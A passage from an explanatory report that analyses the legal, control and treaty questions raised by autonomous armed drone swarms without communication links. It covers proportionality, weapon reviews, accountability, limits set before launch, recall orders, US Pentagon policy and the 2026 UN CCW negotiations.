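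The closest precedent for the launcher hunt is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in use since the early 1990s. As Sari describes it, the Harpy can circle an area when nobody knows where the targets are. It compares radar signals with a stored library of enemy air defences and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. This precedent supports using weapons that search for targets with a distinctive military signal, but it gives much weaker support for attacking vehicles that a camera may confuse with civilian lorries.

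Mines are a less helpful precedent for those who argue that such an attack would be lawful. Like the swarm, mines can strike long after anyone could intervene, and states decided that the general rules were not enough to govern them. In 1907 they agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them, and in 1997 most of the world's states banned landmines designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them.

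### One attack or twenty?

The law applies to each "attack", and lawyers disagree about what counts as one when a single launch leads to many strikes. The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the system selects and engages a particular person or object. By that count, 20 drones that hit 20 vehicles would carry out 20 attacks, all beginning at launch, while five drones that hit the same radar would carry out one.

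Whether a swarm's strikes are judged together or separately affects proportionality. Suppose a swarm attacks ten radar sites and the commander expects one civilian death at each. Destroying one radar may achieve little if the other nine can cover the gap, so each death could be excessive when judged alone. Destroying all ten might make an air campaign possible. Ten countries, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess the military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes serve a common objective, such as destroying one air-defence system, and the attack has defined limits. It does not accept adding together the advantages of unrelated strikes.

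The risk to civilians grows with the number of drones. If each of 20 drones independently has a 5% chance of killing a civilian, the chance of at least one such death is about 64%. A commander who assessed one drone at a time might accept every risk and still launch an attack that will probably kill a civilian.

The harm at each site is harder to judge in advance for a swarm than for a salvo, because coordinating drones can change how many of them strike each site after launch. Suppose planners assign two drones to each site and judge that two warheads beside a clinic would be acceptable. If the drones find three other sites empty, they might send the spare six to the site by the clinic, bringing the total there to eight. This can happen even if planners choose every target in advance. The commander has to judge the worst distribution the software allows, or limit the number of drones per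 site before launch.

### Reviewing behaviour that only a group shows

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a swarm, reviewers have to decide whether the weapon is the single drone or the whole swarm. Tests of a single drone could measure its range and accuracy but would not reveal that eight drones might converge on a clinic.

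The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which arises from the drones' interactions rather than from any one drone. Reviewers could then predict a swarm's effects only as probabilities. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate such effects, and concludes that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful everywhere. Probability alone does not justify that conclusion, because shells also scatter around their aim point. But gunners know how widely shells scatter, while testers may not know the probabilities for a swarm, which is the more serious problem.

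Reviewers can't test every case. A group of 20 drones has more than a million possible combinations of drones lost and drones still flying, even before accounting for weather or jamming. The untested cases matter because a swarm that works in mild conditions can fail in harder ones. In Horaira's simulations, settings that worked well in mild conditions never produced one of the same patterns in the hardest conditions. Reviewers could remove drones and block messages in thousands of simulated runs, repeat a sample of those runs in real flights, and approve the swarm only up to the group size and conditions they tested.

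The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a change, including one that results from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. A system like Scaleout's, which combines training from many units into one model, could therefore need a new review after some updates.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

If a swarm attacks unlawfully, nobody can prosecute the drones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the CCW talks, provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times, because they can't transfer responsibility to machines. They therefore couldn't excuse an attack by blaming the drones, but the draft doesn't identify which person is guilty.

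The commander is the most obvious person to prosecute for an unlawful attack. A commander who sends a swarm into a busy town, knowing that it mistakes delivery vans for launchers, could be prosecuted for launching an indiscriminate attack. A commander who followed the approved limits would be harder to convict if the swarm did something no test had shown. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes. In the Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

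Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be punished for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine fits drone swarms poorly because a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether or how the doctrine would apply to the officer who approved the original target.

A state can be responsible even if no one is convicted. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. That party is liable for compensation where the case demands it, but only if it has violated the rules. If the commander made a reasonable judgement on the information available and civilians died anyway, the state may therefore owe their families nothing under this rule.

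Developers are further from the decision to attack. A programmer who knowingly helps an army target civilians could be an accomplice, and one who hides test failures might face charges or a civil claim under national law. An ordinary coding mistake is unlikely to be a war crime. It may also be impossible to trace a wrong strike to one person's mistake when the work involves many engineers, several suppliers and a model trained on data from different units.

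People who deny there is a gap argue that humans choose to build, approve and launch every swarm, and that the law has never treated every accident with a weapon as a crime. This argument is convincing when someone ignored a known danger, but less so when each person acted reasonably and their decisions together led to civilian deaths. Such cases are more likely when the drones' behaviour arises only in a group. The gap is therefore mainly in criminal liability and compensation for harm that nobody foresaw.

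Lack of proof may make it harder to judge whether an attack was lawful than the wording of the law does. With a remotely piloted drone, investigators can ask for the video and the operator's commands. A swarm without an external link sends no data back, and an attack drone may destroy its own records when it hits the target.

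## Can people control a swarm they cannot contact?

People control such a swarm mainly by deciding before launch what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits can be strict enough for a short flight to an isolated military site. They protect civilians much less during a long search, because they depend on information that goes out of date and on sensors that can fail. A swarm with a working receiver might also obey a recall order, but if the drones send no reports, nobody on the ground will know they have picked the wrong target.

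### In, on or out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually put a person in one of three positions. If the person is "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval before each attack. If the person is "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless the person stops it. If the person is "out of the loop", it attacks and nobody can intervene.

These labels describe only the moment of the strike, when people are always out of the loop if the swarm has no external link. The swarm sent to an ammunition depot and the swarm hunting for rocket launchers therefore get the same label, even though an officer chose the depot and nobody has chosen the launchers. A gunner is also out of the loop once the shell is fired, yet most people would say that someone controlled where it went.

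A swarm's label can also change during a flight. A swarm may begin with an operator approving every target and then lose contact. What it does next depends on its software and the orders people gave before take-off. Just Security points out that only policy keeps some weapons semi-autonomous, so they could choose their own targets if their owners changed the policy.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, more usefully divides control into limits on the weapon, such as its targets and operating time, limits on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians away, and supervision during use. Cutting the external link ends supervision, so people can control the swarm only through limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

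### Limits set before launch

| Limit | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Class of target | Attacks on people or on other kinds of object | The software misidentifies an object, or the object's use changes |
| Area | Attacks outside the place that planners have checked | The drone is wrong about its own position or the target's |
| Duration | Attacks long after the last check | Civilians arrive before time runs out |
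| Number of attacks | A mistake repeated by the whole swarm | Drones out of contact with each other lose count |
| Conditions for breaking off | Attacks when the drones detect a civilian nearby or are unsure of their position | The sensors miss the warning sign |
| Action when a limit is reached | Drones that keep searching or attacking | The fallback is itself dangerous |

The area limit depends on the accuracy of the drone's navigation. If planners have checked a square 2 km on each side, and the drone's position could be wrong by 200 metres, they have to set the limit 200 metres inside the real edge, which leaves 64% of the square. No fixed margin is enough if the drone has only its inertial sensors to navigate by. With the small sensor error described earlier, it would be 1.8 km off after ten minutes, and could be 800 metres outside the square while its software placed it in the centre.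 The drone therefore also has to estimate how uncertain its position is, and stop attacking when the uncertainty exceeds the margin.

The limit must apply to the target's position as well as the drone's, because a drone inside the square may see a vehicle 500 metres outside it. When the limit works, it can make up for a mediocre detector, as it may have done in the Swedish test. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged about 20 of 980 civilian vehicles. If the limit left only 50 of those 980 vehicles in the search, the detector would wrongly flag one on average.

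A time limit is more dependable because the drone needs only a clock. It also backs up the area limit. In still air, a lost drone flying at 15 metres per second can be no more than 4.5 km from its launch site after five minutes, but up to 36 km away after 40 minutes.

Limiting the number of attacks is harder for a swarm than for a single drone. Suppose a commander allows 20 drones to make three strikes in total. If the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate, each group may make three strikes, for a total of six. If every drone is isolated and counts only its own strikes, all 20 could strike.

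Planners could avoid this by giving permission to attack to three specific drones before launch. The swarm could then never make more than three attacks, but it would lose a permitted strike whenever one of those drones crashed. Letting other drones take over the permission would bring back the counting problem, because a drone that has gone silent may still be flying. A strict limit on attacks therefore reduces the swarm's ability to make up for losses, which is one of the main reasons to use a swarm.

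A limit on attacks also doesn't make each attack more accurate. In the same example, 19 of the detector's 39 alarms were correct. If the swarm struck three of those 39 vehicles at random, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was civilian.

Conditions for breaking off an attack protect only the people the drones can detect, and the drones will not detect a family inside a building. If a drone detects a civilian beside its target 90% of the time, and five drones attack five targets that each have a civilian nearby, the chance that at least one drone misses the civilian is 41%, assuming independent errors.

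Planners also have to decide what the drones do when they reach a limit. *Drone Swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mentions an American test in December 2020 in which two bombs followed a programmed playbook and hit the wrong target. According to the US Air Force, the bombs had coordinated their choice of targets, but a software-loading error kept the new coordinates from reaching their navigation systems, so they hit a preset fail-safe location. The fallback worked for a fault nobody had planned for, but in a war someone would also have to make sure the fail-safe location stayed empty.

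Other fallbacks have their own risks. A drone that flies home needs working navigation, and one that lands may leave a live warhead on the ground. Verbruggen compares the danger from failed or shot-down drones to that from unexploded cluster munitions.

### How quickly the information goes out of date

All these limits depend on what the planners knew at launch. Consider an area that civilians have left but still enter at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives within a given time is:

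chance = 1 − e^(−time / average interval)

For a 40-minute flight, the chance is 74%. For a 5-minute flight, it is 15%.

The chance of an arrival depends on the time since somebody last checked the area, which may have been well before launch. An old picture therefore removes much of the benefit of a short flight. If the picture is current at take-off, the chance of an arrival during a 5-minute flight is 15%. If it is already 15 minutes old, it will be 20 minutes old when the flight ends, and the chance rises to 49%.

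| Flight | Age of the picture at launch | Civilians arrive every 30 minutes on average | Civilians arrive once a day on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | New | 15% | 0.3% |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 49% | 1.4% |
| 40 minutes | New | 74% | 2.7% |
| 40 minutes | 15 minutes | 84% | 3.7% |

Choosing an emptier area reduces the risk far more than flying faster. In the busier area, the swarm would have to strike within about 90 seconds of the last check to bring the risk below 5%. In the quieter area, the risk would be below 5% even after a 40-minute flight with an old picture.

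Real arrivals are less regular than the formula assumes. People may all return at once when the shelling stops or a shop opens, so an average from a quiet morning could badly underestimate the risk in the afternoon. But a civilian who enters the area may not be near a target, and the drones may detect the person and break off the attack. The percentages measure how fast the planners' information becomes unreliable, not how likely the swarm is to kill someone.

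### Calling back a silent swarm

A radio-silent swarm can still listen for an order to abort, perhaps from a distant transmitter or a satellite, but the order may not get through. The drones may be behind a hill or out of range, and a jammer near their target can drown out a much more distant transmitter. Because the drones don't reply, the sender can't tell whether they have received the order, and the best remedy is to repeat it. If each broadcast has a 30% chance of reaching a given drone and the failures are independent, the drone has a 97% chance of receiving at least one of ten broadcasts. The chance that all 20 drones in a swarm receive the order is only 56%. Passing it from drone to drone would help a great deal, but would break their radio silence. Under steady jamming, the failures would not be independent, and all ten broadcasts might fail together.

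An enemy could also forge the order and send the whole swarm home. To prevent this, the drones can check each order for a cryptographic signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. But a drone that has the wrong key or receives a damaged message will ignore a genuine order. Designers might accept weaker proof for an abort than for a new target, because missing a genuine abort may kill civilians, which is worse than wasting a mission on a forged one.

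Engineers could also make the drones attack only while they receive a signal that permits it. Jamming would then stop the attack instead of blocking a recall order. This is much safer for civilians, but it defeats the purpose of a swarm built to fight through jamming. If the drones can't tell whether an enemy is jamming the signal or their commander has stopped sending it, someone has to decide in advance whether they should risk abandoning an attack the commander still wants or continuing one the commander has called off.

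Even a perfect recall link helps only if someone knows of a reason to use it. Without hearing from the swarm, people on the ground can still learn of a ceasefire or get a scout's report that evacuees have returned, but they can't learn that a drone has mistaken a delivery van for a launcher. In the Pentagon's June 2026 trial, commanders were able to reject the white pickups because the drones had shown them the proposed targets. If the drones had only been able to receive messages, the commanders would have had no reason to send an order.

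### What the American rule says about losing contact

The US Department of Defense used to have an explicit rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that, if communications weakened or failed, these weapons would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. For example, a drone that lost contact could finish its attack on an approved tank but could not move on to a different one.

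The January 2023 version omits that sentence, but other provisions keep part of its effect. Drones designed to start choosing targets when they lose contact would still count as autonomous and generally need senior approval.

The protection is still weaker than before. The old rule specified what a weapon must not do when it lost contact. The new text lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, and calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". Scharre (2023), who led the group that wrote the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as intended, whereas it previously had to "ensure" this. The new version is stricter in one respect, because it adds limits on area to the existing limits on time.

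Neither version of the directive has a separate lost-communications rule for autonomous weapons, and neither requires a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US Army colonel who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise the engagement, and says he was "simply wrong". A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that such myths hold back weapons the policy allows. The directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but people could exercise that judgement before launch.

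A swarm with no link would still have trouble meeting some of the directive's detailed requirements, such as feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for operators to deactivate its functions. The directive's AI principles also require the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Nobody on the ground could do either after launch, so reviewers would have to decide whether an automatic cut-off was enough. The swarm also couldn't use the exemption from senior review for certain defensive weapons, because an operator has to supervise those weapons. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

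The January 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. The update ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but it is unclear whether the department met that deadline. CSIS reports that the department must then review the directive every year.

Critics feared that the update would loosen the rules. In a letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently" already removed the human-judgement requirement. That seems doubtful, since Gallego was still writing in June about what a revision might remove.

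A draft bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would instead require personnel to "consistently monitor" any autonomous weapon that uses AI. If it became law in that form, an armed swarm that nobody can contact would be very hard to use legally.

### How well do people supervise a swarm?

Even with a working link, a person may not be able to keep up with many vehicles at once. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and were less aware of what was happening. The researchers suggested that performance drops sharply once a task keeps a person busy more than about 70% of the time.

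This gives a rough way to estimate how many drones one person can supervise. If each drone proposes a target every ten minutes and the operator needs 30 seconds to examine it, 14 drones keep the operator busy 70% of the time. Twenty would take all of the operator's time. If the operator spent two minutes on each proposal, the limit would fall from 14 drones to three.

People can direct much larger groups if they don't have to judge individual targets. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Julie Adams of Oregon State University and two colleagues, estimated the mental workload of the commander in DARPA's OFFSET experiments, partly from body sensors. The commander chose tactics for groups of drones and ground robots. The workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.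 The study is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that one person could stop it from hitting the wrong vehicle, since nobody had to approve a real attack.

Verbruggen adds that limited bandwidth may make supervision harder, because the drones also use it to communicate with each other. An operator might then see only a symbol on a map, but would need a clear picture to judge the target.

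People can approve a mistake even when they have only one target to consider. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and little information with which to question the classification.

### Testing how a group behaves

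Since nobody can correct a standalone swarm in flight, testers have to find its mistakes before launch. The Department of Defense requires tests to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but random trials are an inefficient way to find it. If a swarm fails only when three independent conditions occur together, and each is present in one flight in 20, it will fail on average in one flight in 8,000. Testers who ran 3,000 random flights would have a 69% chance of missing the failure.

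Researchers can test swarms better with software that searches for failures. *SwarmFlawFinder* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) sent intruding drones into simulated swarms and measured how much each intruder changed the other drones' behaviour. The program used the results to choose its next tests, concentrating on behaviour that had not appeared in earlier ones. It found 42 flaws in four published swarm algorithms. Similar programs could also search for combinations of lost drones and blocked messages that cause a swarm to break a limit on its attacks.

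Such a search can find only problems that exist in the simulation. A simulation could have shown the algorithm that coordinated the American bombs working perfectly without revealing that someone would load the software incorrectly. Flight tests can expose such errors, but Verbruggen noted in 2021 that outdoor swarm tests were rare and usually involved a few drones, simple missions and outside communications. This decade's research flights, described earlier, suggest that this has only partly changed.

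The directive also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. For a swarm with no link, the correction would reach only drones that hadn't yet taken off.

### Are limits enough?

Some people argue that careful limits set before launch are all the control people need. Planners at headquarters can study the target for hours, consult lawyers and reject the mission, while an operator in the middle of an attack may have only seconds. The Patriot crew and the overloaded navy participants show that a late chance to intervene can be of little use. People who hold this view can also point out that armies have long fired shells and missiles they couldn't recall. The American directive largely fits this view because it requires human judgement but not a communications link.

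The opposing view is that control is meaningful only if someone can intervene when the plan turns out to be wrong. No planner can foresee everything that might enter an area, and a swarm can repeat one error many times. If 20 drones are to make one strike each and a supervisor notices the error after the third, a recall could spare up to 17 targets. A recall can therefore be useful even when the supervisor is too slow to prevent the first mistake. For the supervisor to notice the error, though, the drones must send reports as well as receive orders. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

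Both sides have a point, but about different missions. Limits may well be enough for the depot if the flight is short and the site is isolated, because people have chosen the target and little is likely to change. They probably aren't enough for the launcher hunt in an inhabited district, where the swarm would have to recognise each target without help. The limits would reduce the number of mistakes, but nobody would have a way to notice those that still happened. The duty to cancel an attack is also a reason not to give up a link that the army could keep.

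Before approving a launch, a commander could list the events that would make them call off the attack, then ask whether the drones would detect each one and stop. A drone might recognise a bus beside its target, but it wouldn't detect that the fighting had moved elsewhere or that a ceasefire had begun. If an event the drones would miss is reasonably likely during the flight, the commander needs a recall link, a shorter mission or a different weapon.

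## What rules do governments want, and what have they agreed?

Governments have not agreed on any binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons, including standalone swarms. On 21 November 2026, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on such weapons by 2028. They left open whether it will be a treaty, and any one of them can block it. The leading proposal would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. Its strictest version would still let a standalone swarm map a coastline or strike a depot that people had chosen, but probably not search for its own targets. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because a drone that needs a person's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

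### Should a machine decide who is killed?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted by the American local station WZDM, calls machines that can take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross called for urgent rules and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

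The moral argument against these drones applies even when the software identifies its target correctly. Someone who decides to kill can recognise the victim as a person, hesitate, and answer for the decision afterwards, but a drone that matches a shape to a target profile does none of these things.

If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, more civilians would die under a ban, and its supporters would have to explain why the principle justified those deaths. This is a better reply to the moral argument than the earlier comparison with artillery shells, which is weak because a person decides what a shell should hit. The moral argument is much stronger against a swarm that hunts people than against one that hunts unoccupied radars.

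### Cheap, fast and hard to trace

Another argument for restricting swarms is that they could let far fewer people carry out a mass attack. Flying 10,000 attack drones by hand would take 10,000 pilots. Software that lets one person direct 100 drones would cut that to 100 people, which is most of the reduction, and a standalone swarm would need nobody during the flight. Those 100 people could not examine 10,000 targets carefully, but they could refuse an order or notice that the drones were attacking a crowd. An attacker without pilots would still need factories, explosives and launch crews, which are hard for a small group to obtain on that scale.

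Swarms could also start or widen a war by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Suppose two rival countries patrol a border with armed swarms that meet ten times a day, and each meeting has a one-in-1,000 chance that a drone fires by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken shot within a year is about 97%. If each swarm automatically returns fire, a battle could begin before either government knows about the first shot.

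Governments may find it easier to forgive the loss of a drone than the loss of a pilot. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. Governments could also keep armed swarms away from borders in peacetime. If fighting did break out, however, they could not order a strictly standalone swarm to stop, because it would have no external link to receive the order.

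Radio-silent drones may also let a government attack and then deny responsibility. A treaty on autonomy would do little about this, because salvos of drones flying preset routes are just as hard to trace to a launch site. Wreckage can help investigators, as it did in Zaporizhzhia.

Finally, swarms could spread to armed groups. At the CCW expert talks in September 2026, Armenia's delegate regretted that the revised text did not address the transfer of autonomous military technology or the risk that it would fall into the wrong hands, according to an automatic transcript (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Armed groups don't sign treaties, and they can copy software and buy small drones in shops. But a treaty could restrict exports of complete, tested swarms, which they would find much harder to build than a single drone that dives on a car.

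### Are some swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who studies drones and terrorism, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study published by a US Air Force research centre, that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction. He reasoned that a large one could cause mass casualties and that its drones could not reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers.

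The danger depends heavily on the swarm's size. Twenty drones with a poor detector may attack indiscriminately, but they can't cause mass destruction. A 1948 UN definition of weapons of mass destruction covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Ten thousand drones with 3 kg warheads would carry 30 tonnes of explosive, about one five-hundredth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. But each drone can fly to a victim, while most of a large bomb's energy misses people. If half the drones killed one person each, 5,000 people would die, the upper end of the usual estimates of deaths in the 1988 chemical attack on Halabja in Iraq.

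So Kallenborn's claim is plausible for a swarm of thousands, but no army is known to have flown one that large. The largest test described earlier used 130 real drones and ground robots, with a person in charge.

Kallenborn's point about distinguishing civilians is less convincing as part of a definition. A swarm that reliably killed only the people its owner chose could still carry out a massacre. Coordination isn't essential either, since thousands of independent drones could kill on a similar scale, though they would more often attack the same person.

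Calling a swarm a weapon of mass destruction would not make it illegal. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons ban those weapons by name, and nobody has written an equivalent treaty for swarms. The label might still make governments more cautious about exporting large autonomous swarms.

### Why some governments resist a treaty

Armies need weapons that work when an enemy jams their links, and a ban on drones that choose their own targets would still allow some of them. Drones could still navigate without a link, finish an attack on a target a person had chosen, and divide up targets chosen before launch. They would mainly lose the ability to hunt moving targets without a link and to fight another swarm under heavy jamming.

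Another argument against a permanent ban is that it could do harm, because software may become more accurate than tired or frightened soldiers. But developers have not published the error rates that would show this, and a treaty could allow weapons that passed agreed tests or require a review after some years.

Some governments say existing humanitarian law is enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. That law already covers every attack by a swarm, but it doesn't settle how much checking a machine may do or whether an army may give up the means to cancel an attack. States have written specific rules before when general ones left too much room for dispute. The CCW itself has five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, including one on blinding lasers.

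Opponents of a treaty also fear, with some reason, that rivals would sign and cheat, or not sign at all. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because Russia, which never joined it, had become a greater threat. But that treaty had led its members to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines. A drone treaty without Russia or the United States would not protect a country from either, but it could limit what its members build, buy and sell.

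### Ban some, limit the rest

Most treaty proposals would ban some weapons and regulate others. Switzerland said at the September talks that the text should keep "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to the UN transcript. Governments disagree about which weapons to ban.

A narrow ban would cover only autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking existing humanitarian law. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a broader ban that would also cover autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and any designed or used to attack people. For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It would also restrict where they can be used, for example to places where civilians are absent, and require human supervisors who can step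 in and switch the weapon off.

The table applies both versions to swarms that have no external link. "Untouched" means that only existing law would apply.

| Swarm | Narrow version | ICRC version |
|---|---|---|
| Maps a coastline, unarmed | Untouched | Untouched |
| Flies to an ammunition depot that people chose | Untouched | Untouched |
| Hunts rocket launchers for ten minutes in an empty desert | Limited | Limited, but not allowed if supervision is compulsory |
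| Hunts launchers in an inhabited district | Limited, probably severely | Not allowed, because civilians are present |
| Hunts soldiers | Banned if it can't be used lawfully, for example because it can't recognise surrender | Banned |
| Behaves as a group in ways nobody can predict | Banned if this makes it indiscriminate | Banned |

The desert case matters most for standalone swarms because it depends almost entirely on the rule about supervision. If a person must be able to intervene during every attack, no autonomous weapon without an external link could comply. The ICRC's paper on existing law, however, accepts some weapons that can't be recalled, provided they reliably disable themselves. Negotiators could write the same exception into a new treaty. That exception would make sense for a short flight over empty desert, but it would need strict limits on area and time to stop armies from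 using it for much longer searches.

In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. One of them, that nobody can terminate the device once it has started, fits standalone swarms unusually well. Others included indiscriminate effects and the ability to learn and expand its own functions. If a weapon had to meet all five, few would qualify. A swarm that switched itself off after ten minutes, or whose software couldn't change in flight, could fall outside the definition.

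### A definition that fits a swarm, mostly

The final wording of the CCW experts' definition, quoted in full in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), differs from the June draft described earlier. It now covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", and the attack must be one "that results in loss of life".

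Because the definition includes the word "combination", it would cover a swarm even if no single drone did every job. One drone could find a launcher, a second could decide which drone should attack it, and a third could strike.

But the same word may cover too much. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Sari warns that the new wording could include looser networks, whose members change from one attack to the next. For example, an unarmed swarm could map a district and pass vehicle positions to an armed swarm, which then chooses what to attack. The unarmed swarm might then count as part of the weapon and need a legal review. The expert group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

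The definition refers to loss of life, so read literally, it might not cover a swarm that can destroy only unoccupied radars, although a warhead that misses a radar can kill someone nearby.

The experts' report is a list of elements for a possible instrument, so it creates no new legal duties. According to the UN transcript, some delegations rejected the word "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph to reach agreement. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing and other matters. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted the report as a basis for later work. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough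 to start negotiating a treaty.

### Where governments stood before Geneva

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the question, offered a slower plan with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

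On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote is strong evidence that most countries wanted negotiations, but weaker evidence that they all wanted a treaty, because the resolution asked for "an instrument" without calling it binding. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That would be about three-quarters of the CCW's members if all 98 belong to it.

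| Government | Position around the November conference |
|---|---|
| United States | Voted against the October resolution; preferred national controls and voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | Voted against; refused to accept the word "negotiate" |
| Israel | Voted against; opposed a timetable for binding rules |
| China | Expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one |
| Ukraine | Expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one |
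| Britain | Did not join a 50-country call for a negotiating mandate; preferred a non-binding agreement |
| France and Germany | Joined the 50-country call, but reportedly resisted being bound by new law |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year |

Much of the table comes from two Bot Mutiny summaries of the Guardian's reporting, which are hard to reconcile on the positions of France and Germany. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), both countries called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. A month later, the second summary listed them among the countries that wanted a non-binding agreement. The two countries may have supported negotiations while hoping for a weaker result, or the reports may have simplified their views. In September, France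 told the experts that their text was not a treaty but could serve as the basis for consensus.

The entries for China and Ukraine are also vague, because "support or willingness" could mean anything from campaigning for a treaty to not opposing one. Ukraine has a particular reason to word its position carefully, since its former defence minister has said that its forces are testing weapons that choose their own targets.

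The United States was less hostile in the talks than the vote suggests. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the Americans sought wording everyone could accept. The United States still refused to commit to a treaty and proposed taking five years over the mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

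### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over the agenda, which Russia had blocked. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording of the decision through the last two days. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so he is often critical, but he gives the most detailed account of the drafts.

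| Date | Task proposed or agreed |
|---|---|
| November 2023, previous mandate | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument |
| 23 October 2026, Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

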